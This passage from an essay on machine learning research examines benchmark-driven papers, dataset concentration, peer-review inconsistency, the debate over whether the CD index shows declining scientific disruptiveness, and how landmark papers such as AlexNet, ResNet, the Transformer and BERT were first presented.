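| CVPR (computer vision) | 53% | 41% |
| AAAI (AI in general) | 37% | 36% |
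| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 25% | 28% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 29% | 24% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 22% | 23% |
| ACL (language processing) | 33% | 20% |

Pooling all six gives 33% in 2021 and 29% in 2025. Taken literally, these figures are evidence against the idea that benchmark gains dominate the literature, except perhaps in computer vision.

But as Oh points out, a keyword search for "state-of-the-art" misses authors who write that their model achieves the best performance. The chart team, for example, could report a gain of 1.6 points without using the phrase. The search also wrongly counts abstracts that mention state-of-the-art systems for other reasons, such as explaining why they fail.

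Changes in wording could account for part of the decline at ACL. Authors may still be filling their papers with scores but emphasizing the best ones less. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) complain in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* about computational linguistics' "growing obsession with tables with numbers".

Papers that improve on a benchmark could also be the most common kind without being a majority, for example if they made up 30% of the literature and no other kind made up more than 20%.

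Automatic labelling might eventually produce a better count. For *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), three researchers read 100 abstracts and chose ten values, including performance, novelty and understanding, to use in labelling many more. But when Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling on their own set of papers, it favoured the merits easiest to spot. The program would also have to identify each paper's main claim, which is harder than listing its merits.

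Complaints about benchmark papers predate these counts. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff quotes Jaime Carbonell, who edited the journal *Machine Learning*. Carbonell objected in 1992 that researchers were measuring accuracy on a standard collection of datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task".

### Many papers, few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues studied which datasets researchers use. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets and scores. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

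The median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for dataset use in 2020. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if researchers used them 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language processing.

Most communities created more datasets than they borrowed, but they used the borrowed ones more. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their methods on a dataset built for that task. Datasets introduced by researchers at just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

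Papers that aim to improve benchmark scores would produce this pattern, but so could papers with other aims. Someone studying why image classifiers fail would probably use ImageNet too. Koch and colleagues also give some innocent reasons for the concentration. Researchers need shared datasets to compare their results, and large datasets are expensive to make. The Papers With Code data also has limits, since volunteers supplied much of it and it covered recent papers better.

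Concentration does make a benchmark gain a convenient next project, because the scores to beat are already available.

### How a score helps an overloaded reviewer

Machine learning conferences have grown. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS went from fewer than 100 accepted papers in 1987 to about 4,500. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* lists 11,672 submissions to ICLR in 2025 and 19,814 in 2026, a rise of 70%. ICLR accepted 27% of the 2026 submissions.

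Other researchers review these papers alongside their own work and have little time to do it. NeurIPS scheduled four weeks for reviews in 2026, from 29 May to 25 June, plus a week in July for emergency reviews.

ICLR asks reviewers to answer four questions before recommending a decision: what problem the paper addresses, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is. Significance is the hardest to judge quickly. Suppose a reviewer receives the chart paper and another paper about why systems misread charts. The first has a table comparing 73.0% with 71.4%, so the reviewer can see at a glance that something improved. To judge the second, the reviewer has to know what people already understood about these errors and guess whether the explanation will be useful.

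Authors know that reviewers look for a table comparing their results with the latest state of the art. According to Oh, reviewers routinely ask for this comparison, however modestly authors describe their results, so it makes sense to supply one. Birhane and colleagues report that some reviewers treat a state-of-the-art result as necessary. Authors who have been through review a few times will presumably start choosing projects that produce a good table.

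A benchmark score is easy to read but not necessarily reliable. Trosten writes in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* that researchers usually judge a new deep learning method by a few scores from a single training run. Readers can't tell from these scores how much the result would change if the team trained the system again.

Oh examined the problem on ten public leaderboards that combine scores from several tasks. For each pair of leading models, the model with the better average had to pass three tests:

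- Its average lead had to be more than a fifth of the typical variation in that lead from task to task.
- It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It had to keep its lead after Oh removed the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most.

The better model failed at least one test in more than half of the comparisons. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam for language models, this happened in 53% of comparisons among the top ten models but 20% among the top sixty. The scores were least informative near the top, where people claim records. These results come from public leaderboard entries, not the tables in typical papers, but a table that averages several datasets has the same weakness.

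Merits other than benchmark scores can also substitute for a judgement of importance. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticises the field for rewarding formal guarantees proved for idealised settings. A reviewer can check a proof without deciding whether the theorem matters, though this usually takes longer than reading a table of scores.

The official rules do not require benchmark gains. ICLR's question about significance includes a note that it "does not necessarily require state-of-the-art results", and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* encourages in-depth analysis of existing methods. The pressure probably comes more from reviewers' habits than from the instructions, since ICLR would hardly need its note if every reviewer already agreed with it.

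### When two committees judge the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, sent 10% of that year's submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs ran a variant of the experiment after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

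These rates of disagreement are substantial given that both committees rejected most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 250 papers out of 1,000 and they disagree on 230. Each has then accepted 115 papers that the other rejected, or 46% of its list. Two committees that picked their 250 papers at random would disagree on about 375. So reviewers agree more often than chance would predict, but a second committee would still replace about half of the accepted papers.

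The decisions were no less consistent in 2021 than in 2014, even though the field had grown. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, the 2021 chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), concluded that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the outcomes more arbitrary. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) attributed the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective assessments.

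If reviewers disagree so much, authors have a reason to prefer merits that are hard to dispute, such as a higher benchmark score. But these results don't show that reviewers disagree less about benchmark gains. Comparing the disagreement rate for benchmark-improvement papers with the rates for theory and analysis papers would test this.

Cortes and Lawrence also found where 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared, so a rejected paper can still enter the literature that language models learn from. Conferences probably influence that literature more through what they encourage people to write than through what they reject.

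ICLR's 2026 review process gave more weight to reviewers' first impressions than the organisers had planned. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. In response, ICLR froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the authors replied (ICLR, 2026).

### Paper counts, short projects and computing power

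Unpredictable reviewing also favours researchers who submit often. Suppose every submission has a 25% chance of acceptance. Someone who writes four small papers has a 68% chance of getting at least one accepted in the first round, whereas someone who spends the same time on one large paper has a 25% chance. (This exaggerates the difference, since a large paper may be better and its author can resubmit it.)

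Acceptance matters because people use it to evaluate researchers, as Birhane and colleagues note. A doctoral student who needs several papers before applying for jobs can plan a benchmark project quite accurately. The dataset, the competing scores and often the code already exist, and the student will know when the method has beaten those scores. A project on a new question might take a year and produce nothing that a conference would accept.

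In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Koch and Peterson describe the same incentive. When a paper's significance depends on its score, the "safest career choice" is to get a state-of-the-art result with as few resources as possible, in practice by making a small change to the current best method. The machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho hinted at this in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) when he said that the field could evaluate its work much better "if we don't lazily maximize the number of publications".

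Making a dataset is a less attractive choice because it takes a lot of time and labour, and Koch and colleagues report that the field undervalues it compared with new algorithms.

The cost of computing also limits which projects researchers can choose. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate that training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from scratch costs $1–2 million, far more than most university groups can afford. These groups can still modify a model that a company has released and test it on a standard dataset, but they can also study why the model fails or prove something about a simpler one, neither of which needs much computing power. A shortage of computing power therefore rules out some ambitious projects without pushing researchers specifically towards benchmark gains.

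Companies have the computing power but also their own reasons for caution. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. Company preferences matter more than they used to. Birhane and colleagues found that 24% of the highly cited papers they studied from 2008 and 2009 had authors from companies, compared with 55% of those from 2018 and 2019.

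The evidence about careers is mostly interviews and plausible reasoning. It does not measure how hiring committees weigh four small papers against one bold one, so the strength of this incentive is uncertain.

### How benchmarking helped deep learning and then narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson trace these incentives to a funding crisis. For decades the US defence research agency DARPA gave large grants to a small group of AI researchers and mostly let them set their own direction. In the 1980s the field's leading products, programs built from hand-written rules, performed worse than advertised, and the funding stopped. DARPA's managers wanted a way to see what they were paying for. In 1985 one of them, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in which teams would run their programs on data they had not seen before. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team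 would have to share its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, was on speech recognition and had two entrants. A statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. Entries were scored by a crude count of correctly transcribed words, and the results settled a dispute that had survived years of theoretical debate.

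Benchmarking then spread to other areas, but for about two decades no single method dominated, and several families of methods scored about equally well. Reviewers also cared how much data a method needed and what its inventors could prove about it. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of accuracy alone later largely replaced these plots.

The balance changed in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its design was very similar to that of a 1989 network, but it ran on graphics processors and had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for different techniques up to 2018 and found that work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on rival methods stagnated. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with a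 farm that grows a single crop, because the field became very productive but less varied.

They therefore credit benchmarking with the success of deep learning and blame it for the narrowing that followed. Andrew Gordon Wilson, another researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, agrees that benchmarking helped deep learning succeed. He recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning, and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood.

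Benchmarks can also reward risky work, because a clear win can force sceptical reviewers to take an unfashionable idea seriously. However, Lotfi and colleagues warned that researchers may abandon such an idea before it can win.

Koch and Peterson's history is also weaker evidence about ambition than about variety. Researchers could take big steps or make tiny improvements whether they all used neural networks or were divided among ten competing methods. Koch and Peterson also acknowledge that benchmarking did not cause the narrowing alone. Larger datasets, faster processors and the interests of technology companies all favoured neural networks at the same time, and these causes are hard to separate in a historical account.

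### Papers that succeed without a record score

Koch and Peterson write that state-of-the-art results became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine learning venues. "Necessary" seems too strong, because it conflicts with ICLR's current instructions and because conferences have set up separate routes for other kinds of work.

NeurIPS introduced a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. According to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), a study of dataset concentration by Koch and colleagues won a best paper award in that track without proposing a new model or claiming a record. In 2026 NeurIPS had a main track, a track for evaluations and datasets, and a track for position papers, which argue for a view. NeurIPS (2026) also invited presentations of 88 journal papers, including eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. Even for proposed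 competitions, NeurIPS asks in its reviewing guidelines for scientific insight and "not just a leaderboard".

Researchers can also start a new conference if the existing ones don't suit them. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR in 2013 as a venue for deep learning (*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, 2025).

The special tracks are still small. In 2025 NeurIPS considered 21,575 submissions to its main track and 1,995 to its datasets track. It accepted 40 position papers and 5,290 main-track papers. Theory and analysis papers can also appear in the main track, so these figures understate how much other work NeurIPS accepts. But the datasets track may also lead to more benchmark-improvement papers, because each successful new benchmark gives researchers another score to improve.

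## Whether science has become less disruptive

Nobody has published a sound count of benchmark-improvement papers, but researchers have measured more broadly whether new work replaces earlier work or builds on it. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less likely to replace earlier work. If they are right, a language model trained on the literature learns mostly from work that extends existing ideas. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique attributing most of the decline to missing data, along with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk.

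### How the CD index works

Both sides use the CD index, which is based on what later papers cite. To calculate it for one paper, researchers usually take the papers published in the next five years and count three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

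The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If 6 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 3 cite both, and 5 cite only the references, the paper's CD index is (6 − 3)/14, or about 0.21. The index would be 1 if all 14 cited the paper but not its references, and −1 if all 14 cited both.

The CD index is based on the idea that people stop citing older work once a new paper has made it unnecessary. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later researchers no longer needed the earlier models. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because people kept citing the theorems it used. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant or unambitious.

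A score near 0 is even harder to interpret. If 500 papers in the example, instead of 5, had cited only the references, the index would be 0.006. A timid paper could get that score, but so could a bold one that few people noticed. The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the measure altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

### The decline reported in 2023

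Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their main results for papers came from Web of Science, a commercial database, and covered 1945 to 2010. The average CD index fell in every field. These are the largest and smallest percentage declines for papers and for patents:

| | First year | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 |
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 |
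| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 |

Most of the fall came early in each period. For patents, the average began to level off between 2000 and 2005.

The verbs in titles changed too, from ones such as "produce" and "form" in the earliest decade to ones such as "improve" and "enhance" in the latest. This evidence doesn't depend on citations and suggests a shift towards small gains, though fashions in titles can change without the research changing. The study also found that the ratio of distinct words to total words fell, but that ratio tends to fall as a body of text grows, because authors reuse common words.

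### What happens when a database loses the references

If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both 0. The index is then F/F, which equals 1 for any paper that has been cited. In the worked example, the 3 papers that cited both the paper and its references would seem to cite only the paper, and the 5 that cited only its references would drop out, so the score would rise from 0.21 to 1.

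Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this had happened on a large scale. They noticed that a bug in the plotting software had left the highest scores out of two charts in the 2023 study. The charts omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a CD index of exactly 1, but the averages still included them.

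Holst and colleagues then drew random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They checked the original documents and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references. Such records made up a larger share of older work, so older work looked more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed these records, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

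They repeated the analysis on 1.7 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010, the part of their data closest to machine learning. About 182,000 had a score of 1, and 85% of those had no recorded references. Removing the top scores eliminated the decline here too.

*Nature* published a later version of this critique on 12 August 2026 under a milder title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. But Vincent Ginis, who led the research, told his university, VUB in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. He added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

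### Where the two sides still differ

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Nature* the same day. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, they used the critics' dataset, measure and statistical model and still found a large decline. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), an earlier version of the reply, gives the details.

The model estimates how the CD index changes with publication year, after allowing for a work's field, its number of references and similar factors. Holst and colleagues added a variable that marks works with no recorded references, so that those works no longer distort the trend. Both sides published estimates of the decline:

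| | Without the added variable | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in SciSciNet, 1944–2011 (Holst and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Papers in Web of Science, 1945–2010 (Park and colleagues) | not given | 0.082 |
| Patents, 1980–2010 (Holst and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Patents, 1980–2010 (Park and colleagues) | not given | 0.155 |

For patents, the two sides get practically the same result and describe it accurately, but with different emphasis. Holst and colleagues stress that more than half of the decline disappears, while Park and colleagues stress that a substantial decline remains.

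For papers, the estimates differ by a factor of two, and the two sides disagree about how much the remaining decline matters. Holst and colleagues describe the decline as largely negated. Park and colleagues point out that it is still statistically significant, even in Holst and colleagues' results. But with tens of millions of papers, even a very small decline would be statistically significant.

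Park and colleagues therefore also compare the size of the decline with differences between papers. A change of 0.082 is close to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and an average Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. An increase of that size would also move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. These comparisons make the decline look dramatic, but they also show that papers cluster tightly on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Nobel-winning papers score only 0.09 above average, so the index doesn't separate great work from ordinary work very well.

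The two sides also disagree about the data. Web of Science is not open to everyone, so Holst and colleagues relied partly on SciSciNet, a free alternative. Park and colleagues found that a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could match to another database were not research. They included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, which have no references because such works rarely do. Non-research records fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, so some of the apparent improvement in record-keeping was a change in what the database contained. This doesn't make the decline measured in SciSciNet any more reliable, since a children's book with a CD index of 1 distorts the average as much as a paper with lost references.

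It does matter for Web of Science, because the 2023 study had excluded such material. Only 4.3% of the study's papers had a score of 1, compared with 23.1% in SciSciNet. Park and colleagues also looked up the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand. Web of Science contained 48 of them. It had proper references for 45, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. The 93% error rate therefore can't be applied to the original data.

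Holst and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. When they dropped every paper with a score of 1 from the original Web of Science results, the decline almost vanished there too. But dropping those papers also removes any that really did replace their predecessors. Park and colleagues argue that some famous papers had no references because they had no precedent to cite, and give Dennis Gabor's invention of holography as an example.

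The 2023 study's simulation is also disputed. The study shuffled citations at random while keeping each paper's publication year and its numbers of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average CD index fell almost exactly as much in the shuffled networks as in the real one. They attributed this to papers without references, which still have none after shuffling.

Park and colleagues reply that shuffling also leaves R almost unchanged, so the two averages should move together anyway. When they left R out of the formula, the real average fell and the shuffled one stayed flat. But they report that the shuffled average stayed at about 1, the top of the scale, because after shuffling hardly any paper cites both another paper and its references. This makes the comparison weak. They did find a significant decline with a better test, which controlled for each paper's own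 score in the shuffled networks.

The Economist reported that the argument over data continues. Holst says his team reconstructed how the 2023 study used Web of Science, while Funk says they did so improperly. Someone with full access to Web of Science could make progress by drawing a random sample of its papers with no recorded references and checking the originals for references. Until then, the original curves most plausibly exaggerated, by a lot, a real but modest decline.

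### Longer reference lists and missing old patents

Even with perfect records, the CD index could fall for reasons unrelated to disruption. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show this by rewriting the formula:

CD = [(F − B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

In the worked example this is 0.33 divided by 1.56, which again gives 0.21. The numerator always lies between −1 and 1, but R has no upper limit. Authors now cite more papers than they used to, so more later papers will happen to share a reference with any given paper. If R in the example rose from 5 to 50, the score would fall from 0.21 to 0.05, even though citations to the paper itself had not changed.

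To correct for this, one version of the 2023 study's analysis subtracted the number of references in a paper from R, and it still showed a decline. This correction seems weak because a single well-known reference can add hundreds of later papers to R. Leaving R out altogether doesn't fully solve the problem either. Petersen and colleagues note that habits such as self-citation raise B, which makes papers look less disruptive.

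Petersen's team also reanalysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and concluded that, after adding controls, the trend was no larger than noise. According to The Economist, they think disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. However, their sample begins after the steepest part of the reported decline and leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations. The citation limit removes many of the papers most likely to have changed a field.

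The digital patent records in the 2023 study also begin only in 1976, so a patent granted in 1980 loses far more of its references to older work than one granted in 2005. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, restored these references and found only a marginal decline. When they also included citations involving patent applications, the number of highly disruptive patents increased, particularly from 2008.

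### An inventory of 105 studies

Park, Leahey and Funk argue that their result no longer depends on one dataset. With two colleagues, they compiled an inventory of studies in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They began with 1,587 works that cite any of four well-known papers on disruption, added others by hand, and kept the 105 with evidence about trends over time. They classed 96 of these as showing a decline. The other nine report a rise, no clear trend, or a mixture of decline and recovery.

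INSEAD describes these as more than 100 independent studies, but they add less evidence than that suggests. At least 27 use Microsoft Academic Graph or SciSciNet, which was built from it, so any gaps in the older records could affect all 27. At least seven of the studies have Park, Leahey or Funk as an author.

Wu and colleagues also assign some of the arrows generously. They count the critique by Holst and colleagues as evidence of decline because its regression still shows one. They also count an earlier paper by Petersen's team, although that paper attributes the decline to citation inflation. Another entry finds that predatory journals publish less disruptive papers and have gained market share, and treats this as indirect evidence of decline. The tally shows that researchers often measure a decline, but not how large the decline is after correction.

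The studies that don't use citations are more useful, since missing references can't affect them. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured how often new firms displace old ones, or compared the sound of 27,352 songs in a Brazilian genre called forró. These results make it less likely that a database error explains the whole pattern. But new firms could be displacing old ones less often for many reasons, and data on firms and songs don't measure how ambitious research papers are.

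### A smaller share, but about as many papers

The average disruptiveness of papers can fall while the number of highly disruptive papers stays the same. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers one year and 100 of them are highly disruptive. If it later publishes 100,000 papers a year and 100 of those are highly disruptive, the share has fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

Park, Leahey and Funk reported in 2023 that the number of highly disruptive papers had held steady, and called this the conservation of highly disruptive work. Li, Lin and Wu found a similar result in a study of 41 million papers. The share of papers with a CD index (a measure of disruptiveness) above 0 fell from nearly half in 1965 to less than a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

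The stable number of highly disruptive papers makes the decline less alarming. Growth in publishing may have added many consolidating papers without crowding out disruptive ones. But this count depends on the reliability of the index. If missing references gave some early papers very high scores, the real number of highly disruptive papers could have grown.

When the number of highly disruptive papers published each year is stable but their share falls, developers can still train a language model on about as many new ones each year, along with older ones, but these papers make up less of the text. A model that reproduced the true proportions would therefore propose similar work less often.

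### Mixed results for AI research

Several researchers have found rising disruption in AI and some other fields. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, studied hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. The average disruption index rose sharply after 2010 for university teams, company teams and mixed teams. It was 42% higher for company teams' papers than for university teams' papers.

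Liang and colleagues suggest that company teams score well because they often propose new neural network designs that make earlier ones outdated. This is plausible, but a benchmark improvement can also make its predecessor outdated, which is a problem for using the index to measure ambition.

Suppose the invented chart paper, with its gain of 1.6 points, becomes the baseline that later authors try to beat. Of the next ten relevant papers, eight cite it but none of its references, one cites it and a reference, and one cites only a reference. Its CD index is (8 − 1)/10, or 0.7, which is higher than that of Watson and Crick's DNA paper. If later authors compared their systems with several older ones instead, the chart paper's index could easily fall below 0. The index would depend on which baselines people cite, even though the size of the paper's contribution would be the same.

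Liang and colleagues also measured how unusual the combinations of references in each paper were. University teams scored higher on this measure, with a median in 2020 that was 2.8 times that of company teams, even though company teams' papers were more disruptive on average. Another study in the inventory found that AI researchers who moved from universities to companies went on to produce less disruptive work. The two findings about disruption could be compatible, because this study follows people who changed jobs, while Liang and colleagues compared teams.

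*Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (Tang, Li and Yi, 2024) examined 646,100 AI papers from 1950 to 2019. The inventory also reports that this study found disruptiveness declined until 2014 and then showed "startling upward trends" during the deep learning era. But the abstract uses those words to describe affiliation diversity, meaning how varied the authors' institutions are. It doesn't mention any rise in disruptiveness, and its main finding is that papers with diverse affiliations were up to 1.75% less disruptive. The inventory's entry is therefore weak support for a rise, though Liang and colleagues provide separate evidence of one.

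More recent evidence comes from *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a student project by Lau and Lau at the University of Hong Kong. They collected 16,202 papers from CVPR, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Average disruption fell in 2021 and rose through 2023 and 2024. The newest papers had a year or two at most to gather citations, so the latest part of that rise may not last.

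The inventory includes other studies that found AI work becoming less disruptive. One scored 665,000 papers by AI researchers on their content rather than their citations. *Decreasing disruption and increasing concentration of artificial intelligence*, by Likun Cao and Xintong Cai, examines US AI patents from 1976 to 2020 and reports a noticeable decline in disruption over the past two decades in nearly every branch of AI. The missing pre-1976 references are probably a smaller problem for these two decades than for the 1980s, but the most recent patents have had little time to gather citations. Patents also cover what companies want to protect, which may differ from what researchers publish.

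The decline looks steep within one specialised area. *Mapping Literature Landscapes with Data-Driven Discovery* (2024) found that the CD index of papers on MOEA/D, an algorithm for optimisation problems with several competing goals, fell from 0.54 in 2009 to 0.10 in 2022. A similar decline probably happens with many successful methods, because later papers refine the method and keep citing the ones that established it. AI as a whole could still become more disruptive if researchers regularly abandoned old methods for new ones.

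### From a citation trend to the typical machine learning paper

Even if it were undisputed that science has become less disruptive, that would not show what the typical machine learning paper is like, because a decline is only a change over time. Suppose 4 papers in every 100 once opened new lines of research and now only 2 do. The other 96 or 98 could be benchmark improvements, theory or new datasets in either period.

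A rising CD index in AI wouldn't show that the typical paper had become more ambitious either. If new systems replace old ones every few months, the index could rise while most papers still report small gains on standard benchmarks. Reviewers who expect a comparison with the latest system might even push the index up, because authors would cite that system and stop citing the ones it outperformed.

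None of these studies of AI research tested whether the CD index separates benchmark improvements from more ambitious work. Researchers could test this by labeling the main claim of each paper in a random sample without seeing its citations, then comparing the CD scores of benchmark-improvement papers with those of the rest.

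## How breakthrough machine learning papers were first presented

Several of the most influential machine learning papers mainly presented benchmark gains, so at the time they could have looked like better versions of the chart paper. Others presented a new framework, a set of measurements or a new way to use a model, and claimed few records or none. In both groups, the claim in the abstract often differs from the reason the paper later became important.

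### Papers presented as benchmark gains

The AlexNet paper comes closest to making a pure benchmark claim. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a neural network to sort photographs from a 2010 ImageNet contest into 1,000 categories. For 17.0% of the test images, the correct category was not among the network's five best guesses (the conference's web page gives 18.9%). In the abstract, they called this result "considerably better than the previous state-of-the-art". Later systems soon passed that score, but the paper is famous because it drew much of the field towards neural networks.

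*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. This was puzzling because extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, so adding them should never make a network fit its training images worse. The team added shortcuts that carry the input of every few layers past them and add it to their output, so the layers only have to learn a correction to that input.

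Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network misclassified 28.5% of ImageNet images, slightly more than an 18-layer network did. Adding shortcuts, which required no extra parameters, reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%. This is much clearer evidence that the main idea helped than the ablation in the invented chart paper, where the idea in the title contributed 0.3 points.

The second half of the abstract of "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" is mostly about contests. A combination of the paper's networks, known as ResNets, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest, missing the correct category in its five best guesses for 3.57% of images. The team also took four other first places that year. Kaiming He and his colleagues expected the networks' shortcuts, which add the input of a group of layers to its output, to help with problems outside vision. They were right, since the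 Transformer, published two years later, used them throughout.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a better system for translation. Most earlier systems processed a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow because each step depended on the previous one. The Transformer processes all the words at once using attention, a weighted average in which the network calculates how much each word should draw on every other word.

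The team measured translations by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The Transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier combination of systems, and needed about 30% as much computing power to train. Its score from English to French was 41.8 in the abstract but 41.0 in the text of the results section. The paper also includes an ablation, in which, for example, using one attention unit per layer instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9.

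The Transformer paper has every part of the invented chart paper: a known task, an altered method, a table of scores and an ablation. Besides translation, Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on parsing English grammar and planned to try it on images, audio and video. But their conclusion does not mention training one large model on general text and then using it for many tasks, which is how the Transformer became the basis of today's language models.

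Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took a step in that direction, using a Transformer almost identical to the original. They hid 15% of the tokens in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. They then trained a separate copy a little further for each task. The abstract lists new records on eleven tasks, including these:

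| Benchmark | BERT's score | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE (a collection of language tasks) | 80.5 | 7.7 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 86.7 | 4.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage) | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (the same, with some unanswerable questions) | 83.1 | 5.1 |

BERT's gain on SQuAD 1.1 was smaller than the chart paper's 1.6 points, so someone who saw only that result could not have guessed which paper mattered more.

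Devlin and colleagues presented BERT's use of context from both directions as their main advance, and argued that left-to-right training was "sub-optimal for sentence-level tasks". Most chatbots are now built on left-to-right models, which predict each token from the text before it. The broader method of pretraining on general text and then adapting the model has remained in wider use, but other researchers had used it before BERT.

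### Papers presented in other ways

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) proposed training two networks against each other. One produces fake examples, such as images, and the other estimates whether an example is real. As the second gets better at spotting fakes, the first has to produce more convincing ones. The paper proved that under idealised conditions this contest has a single solution, in which the fakes match the real data and the second network gives every example a 50% chance of being real.

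"Generative Adversarial Nets" includes a table of scores, with mixed results. The method scored 225 on handwritten digits, ahead of the best competitor's 214, but 2,057 on faces, behind a competitor's 2,110. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this way of scoring works poorly for complex data, and they made "no claim that these samples are better than samples generated by existing methods". The framework mattered far more than the scores, because it became a leading way to generate realistic images.

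Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, claimed no record at all. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its training data or the computing power, and some of the trends covered more than a ten-million-fold range. For model size they fitted the formula

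L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, as long as there is enough data and training.

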